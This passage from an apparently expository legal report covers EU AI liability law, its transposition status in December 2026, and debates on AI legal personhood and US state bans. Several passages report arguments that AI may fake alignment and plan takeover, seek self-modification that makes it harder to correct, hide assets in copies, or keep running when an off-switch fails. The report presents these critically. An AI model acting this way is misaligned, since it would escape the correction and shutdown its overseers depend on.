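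Bertolini and Episcopo had criticised the experts' wording as vague, and businesses have made the same complaint about the directive's wording. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's progress report *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Sweden and Finland had meanwhile dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which may make the presumptions easier for victims to use.

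The directive keeps the development-risk defence, which the experts opposed, but lets member states exclude it under certain conditions. Faegre Drinker found that the drafts in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Czech Republic retained the defence, as did Hungary's new law, with some exceptions for medicines in Hungary and genetic engineering in Germany. Finland chose to exclude it, but had already done so under the old directive, so that choice probably owes little to the experts.

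| The experts' proposal | Proposals of 2020 and 2022 | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators of risky technology | In the Parliament's draft; not in the Commission's | No general EU rule |
| Vicarious liability for machines used like human helpers | Left to national law | Left to national law |
| Product liability for software and later updates | Proposed by the Commission in 2022 | Adopted |
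| No development-risk defence | Commission kept the defence | Defence kept, though states may exclude it |
| Easier proof for victims | In both Commission proposals of 2022 | Adopted for defective products only |
| Compulsory insurance for some risky technology | In the Parliament's draft; postponed by the Commission | No general rule for AI |

### Influence or resemblance?

The experts' influence is clearest in the Parliament's 2020 draft. Its definition of a backend operator, as someone who continuously defines the features of a technology and provides essential support, repeats theirs almost word for word. Two of the sixteen experts, Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch, later wrote a comparative study of civil liability for AI with the American legal scholar Mark Geistfeld. The Commission published the study in 2021 and used it in preparing the AI Liability Directive. Neither the Parliament's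 draft nor the directive became law.

The similarities are weaker evidence of the report's influence on the directive that did become law. The experts pointed out that two EU directives of 2019 on consumer contracts already made sellers responsible for digital content and updates, and said their own proposal followed much the same logic. In 2018 the Commission had also published an evaluation of the 1985 directive, and the other formation of its expert group dealt specifically with that directive. Lawmakers could have arrived at liability for software and updates without reading the 2019 report, though it probably helped make the idea respectable.

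### The position in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. In June, Faegre Drinker counted only Hungary as finished and found no significant progress in 13 states, including France, Spain and Poland. Germany's parliament has since passed the necessary law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reported. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only in late October, and by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

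Delay matters because a directive generally binds states, not private companies, so a victim in a country that is late to transpose it cannot simply rely on it against a manufacturer. Courts there must still interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible. Even in Germany and Hungary, the new rules apply only to products that reach the market on or after 9 December. If a delivery robot went on sale in November, its victims will usually have to rely on the old rules, even if the accident happens years later.

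Victims of harm not caused by a defect still depend mostly on national law. Existing strict liability for cars probably covers self-driving cars too, but the experts found that the rules for other machines differ widely between countries. The directive also does not help someone who has only lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures people but not if it loses their money. The article gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses from its AI agent. The experts had not proposed closing this gap, and noted that strict liability typically does not cover purely financial loss.

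## The debate on AI personhood since the report

### A taxi with shareholders

Under the 2019 report, victims of an autonomous machine would have several people to sue. Bertolini and Episcopo wanted a single defendant for each kind of technology and suggested that it could sometimes be the machine itself. They accepted that machines are things and that finding 8 is probably right for many of them. But lawmakers have long made companies legal persons for purely practical reasons, and Bertolini and Episcopo saw no reason to rule out doing the same for some machines.

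Their machine would have an entry in a public register, disclosure duties, a minimum capital and possibly insurance. The businesses that build and run it would own its shares. Suppose a carmaker holds 50 percent of a self-driving taxi, a software company 30 and a local fleet manager 20. They would divide the fares and the cost of accidents in those proportions. An injured cyclist would sue the taxi without having to find out which of them made the mistake. Some of the fares would stay in the taxi's account to pay such claims.

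This meets two of the experts' objections, since the shareholders put money into the taxi and the taxi earns more from fares. The scheme is a weaker answer to their main objection, that legal personality is unnecessary, because the three businesses could already found an ordinary company, give it the taxi and divide its shares in the same way. Lawmakers could require this before licensing a taxi. It is hard to see what making the taxi itself a legal person would add.

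Bertolini and Episcopo also accused the experts of adopting "a strict ontological perspective", meaning that they had rejected legal personality because of what machines are. This is mostly wrong, because the experts' arguments about assets, caps and insurance all concern whether legal personality would be useful, and they wrote only that there was "currently" no need for it. It is fairer to criticise them for reaching the same conclusion about everything from drones to trading software after working through a single example, a car.

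In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022), Bertolini and Episcopo develop a useful distinction between making a robot a legal person because of its nature and doing so only to separate a pot of assets from everyone else's. Only the first might also entitle the robot to rights that protect its own interests. They describe the purpose of the second partly as shielding humans from the legal and economic consequences of what the machine does, which is what critics of the 2017 proposal had feared.

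### One fleet, a hundred legal persons

The Brazilian legal scholar Avila Negri complained in *Robot as Legal Person* (2021) that supporters of electronic persons tend to use the company as a model as if it had never caused any trouble. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines some of that trouble in *Personhood for AI Entities* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He treats AI personhood ("personhood" is the usual American term for legal personality) as a grant of limited liability and asks under what conditions owners and developers would still take enough care.

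His first worry is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 5 million euros and runs 100 delivery robots. If one robot causes an accident with losses of 1 million, the company can pay in full. Now suppose that each robot is a legal person with a compulsory minimum capital of 50,000 euros, and the company spreads its 5 million evenly over the 100 robots. Every robot meets the legal minimum, but the victim can collect only 50,000, because the other 4.95 million belongs to the 99 robots that had nothing to do with the accident. If each group of five robots were one legal person instead, the victim would collect 250,000 and still bear three quarters of the loss.

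Owners can also split a business into several ordinary companies, but each company needs accounts, filings and usually a director. Little would discourage an owner from creating a hundred AI entities. Lawmakers could raise the minimum to 1 million per robot, but the owner would then have to tie up 100 million for a fleet that rarely has more than one serious accident at a time.

Zucca's second worry is that many of these entities will run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together. An insurer might cover 10,000 robots, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a 1-million-euro accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and in most years between four and 16. A premium of 1,000 euros per robot covers the average cost of 10 million euros a year. But the accidents might instead come from a flaw in the shared model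 that, once in 1,000 years, makes every robot crash on the same day. The average cost would be the same, but the insurer would pay nothing for centuries and then owe 10 billion euros at once.

Capital rules may not cover this danger at all. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 percent standard, which requires insurers to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. A flaw that appears once in 1,000 years is rarer than that, so in this simple case the standard requires no capital for it. If the developer halved the risk, the expected harm would fall by 5 million euros a year, but the capital requirement would stay the same and nobody would be rewarded for the improvement.

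Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles its loans and sells them to investors, who lose money if the bank lent carelessly. The victims are like those investors, except that they cannot set a price for the risk. Banks that sell loans this way must keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca thinks a model's developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the robots' owners cannot pay, and the full harm from its defects if nobody can observe its safety work. If a faulty update made the 100 delivery robots cause losses of 100 million euros, the fleet could pay 5 million. A developer responsible for 5 percent of the rest would pay less than 5 million, and about 90 million of the victims' losses would remain uncompensated.

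He would accept limited liability for AI entities if the law added together the liabilities of entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held capital to pay for them. He wants capital rules judged both by the incentives they create and by whether firms stay solvent. EU law partly provides for developer liability, since the new product liability directive covers defective software, but it does not require developers to set capital aside.

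Under Zucca's conditions, most of the money would come from the fleet's owner and the developer, whom victims could sue just as well if the robots were property. His economic argument therefore supports the experts' conclusion. It also weakens the case for a compulsory minimum fund, which is the best answer to their worry about caps. Such a fund looks like a decent safeguard for one car, but it protects victims much less when one owner can have a hundred.

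### Agents that work alone

The experts assumed that some existing person can generally answer for harm caused by autonomous technology. This assumption is harder to defend for AI agents than for cars, because an agent may work for months without supervision, control money, or run on a model that anyone can download.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives the difficulty of proving fault as a reason to keep legal personality available for advanced agents. If a landlord lets an agent manage a block of flats, for example, it might reduce the ventilation after eight months to save electricity, and a visitor might fall ill. Nobody told the agent to do this, and a court may find that nobody was careless. But the experts' premise is about risk rather than fault. The landlord chose to use the agent and saves money by it, so lawmakers can make him strictly liable. EU law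 has no general strict liability for operators, though lawmakers could fill that gap without creating a new legal person. The article also accepts that existing rules, possibly including strict liability, can deal with today's large language models.

If an agent controls a bank account or digital wallet, that money partly resolves the experts' question about who would fund it. But without legal personality, the agent cannot own the money. Someone else normally does, and the victim can sue that owner. Personality is more relevant if the aim is to give the agent assets of its own that it could lose.

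In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that humans do not want, and fear that the resulting conflict could turn violent. They have proposed letting advanced systems own property and make contracts, so that the legal system can hold them accountable. According to AI Frontiers, an agent with goals needs money and computing power to achieve them, so a court could punish it by taking its money or barring it from computers, whether or not it is conscious.

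Finding 8 concerns who would compensate victims, so it does not answer Salib and Goldstein's argument about what would make the machine behave. But their proposal also has problems. Fines influence companies largely because the humans inside them fear losing money or going to prison, and, as AI Frontiers concedes, nobody yet knows whether an AI system would respond the same way. An agent that can copy itself or create new entities could also hide its money in them, much as Zucca's owners could. Property might also help a misaligned system gain power, although a sufficiently capable one might do so without legal status.

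*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further. It argues that AI systems will learn to fake agreement with human values and secretly plan a takeover as long as humans force those values on them and deny them the right to apply the values to themselves. It concludes that alignment requires giving the systems legal personality and the right to modify their own workings. The second right is a questionable safeguard, because a system that only pretended to share human values could use it to make itself harder to correct.

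In practice, openly released models are the hardest case for the experts' position. The developer may be unable to withdraw or repair a model once others have copied it, and the EU's product liability rules exempt free software developed outside commercial activity. The person who started the agent may be anonymous. Abbott and Sarch thought it rare for a harmful program to have no identifiable human behind it, but that assumption looks less safe for agents that anyone can run. Still, somebody started the agent, so the problem is usually finding that person. Legal personality would do little to help the victim, since people who hide from liability are unlikely to register their agents and fund them.

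A compensation fund would help more. Bertolini and Episcopo thought the experts' proposed fund for uninsured or unidentified machines was too narrow. They wanted funds that pay without proof of fault wherever the insurance market fails, for example because a risk is too hard to calculate. They suggested financing some of these funds from taxes. Such a fund could pay the victim of an anonymous agent without making the agent a legal person.

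In some recent American lawsuits, by contrast, the company was easy to find and disputed its liability. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe a wrongful-death case against the chatbot company Character.AI after a fourteen-year-old boy killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability did not apply because it offered a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Stanger and Schneier want humans to remain answerable for the machines they build. The case fits the experts' premise and also shows that a company can try to escape liability without anyone treating its AI as a legal person.

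An agent might also get most of the benefits of legal personality through company law. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that Delaware is exploring a single-member entity, similar to a limited liability company, that an AI agent would run entirely. The company itself would be the legal person. Finding 8 would not prevent this because it does not cover company law. Zucca's warnings would apply in full if agents could found these companies cheaply.

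### Personality for the machine's own sake

Much of the recent literature is about whether an AI could deserve rights, a question the experts left open. It relies on a distinction between two kinds of legal person. The state creates companies and can dissolve them, whereas humans are natural persons, whose basic rights it recognises but cannot revoke. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports a growing consensus that the reasons for considering AI personhood at all are reasons for treating AIs as natural persons. That consensus is hard to see in the work of Zucca, who studies limited liability for AI entities, or of Salib and Goldstein, who propose letting AIs own property and make contracts.

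Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, oppose both kinds of personhood. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if these systems were conscious, they argue, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, increasingly so because frontier systems work like swarms. If a thousand copies of a model work on one task and then stop, it is unclear which of them would be the person, or whether there would be one at all. It would be just as unclear to lawyers whom to sue and whose money to seize.

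Hoel and Aguirre oppose company-style personhood because they see almost any right for AI as a step on a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Machine-run companies are a plausible way for this to happen, because they could own property and make contracts on a scale that no human firm could match. But giving a robot only a duty to pay, as in the Parliament's 2017 wording, would not obviously be a step in that direction. Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations come closest to those of the 2019 report. They want a natural person in control of every AI system, a register of AIs, and decisions that a court can read, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability.

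The legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon ask what the law should do if someone builds a system that merits natural personhood. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not recommend building a system that would. Several prominent people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, have opposed AI rights because they might prevent humans from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that AI rights would not prevent this under US law.

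Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which deletes it. Only deletion would clearly violate a right to continued existence. To protect others, the law already restricts human liberty through measures such as quarantine and pre-trial detention, provided there is a proper procedure. Alexander and Simon would treat the suspension of an AI in the same way, with periodic or continual review. They see no difficulty with company-like AI persons, because the state can already dissolve a company.

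There is a good case that rights and an off-switch are legally compatible. The switch may not work in practice, however, since a court order to suspend a system is of little use if a copy is running elsewhere. A system that never passes its safety review is also a harder case than quarantine, which normally ends. Its suspension could last forever, and it would then be difficult to say how the off-switch differed from the kill-switch.

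None of this contradicts finding 8. But if an AI became a natural person and injured someone, the experts' question about money would arise again, because human rights would not give the AI the means to pay compensation.

### Bans in American states

Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personality, declare it non-conscious, or both, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* recounts. Four of the bills have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Their sponsors did not give the 2019 report as a reason, and some of the laws had little to do with AI.

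Idaho's governor signed the first such law on 31 March 2022, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2022). Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", while protecting companies and other bodies that the state already recognised. According to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’*, the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from using some of the rights of a person to protect animals and nature, whereas the EU experts had considered whether autonomous systems needed legal personality for liability purposes.

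Utah's law has a similar origin and has been in force since May 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories, including AI, land, plants and the weather. Its definition of personhood covers the rights and obligations of companies as well as humans, so it would rule out legal personhood for Bertolini and Episcopo's taxi as well as human rights for a robot. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the list. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river.

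North Dakota's ban, which became law in April 2023, arose from fears that digital systems would replace human government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its statutes. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, including two that have little to do with compensating victims: companies had appointed robots as chief executives, and candidates had tried to run chatbots for office.

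Some lawmakers reached the experts' conclusion independently. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports their concern that legal personality would let companies evade responsibility for what their AI does, the moral-hazard objection Europeans made in 2017. But a ban on personality does not by itself make anyone pay compensation. The experts combined finding 8 with proposals on who should be liable, whereas the state laws mostly leave that to existing rules. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes a similar criticism and recommends that legislators clarify liability directly and postpone any lasting decision on personality.

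The bans change little for now, since AI systems had no legal personality in these states before. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers explains, is to prevent judges from recognising it in future. They also leave unclear whether an AI may run a company that is itself a legal person, so an arrangement like the one Delaware is exploring might not be covered.

In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill targets people who use AI to commit a crime and then blame the AI. Like the EU experts, Camuel wants humans to answer for their machines, but her bill concerns punishment, while the experts were asked about compensation.
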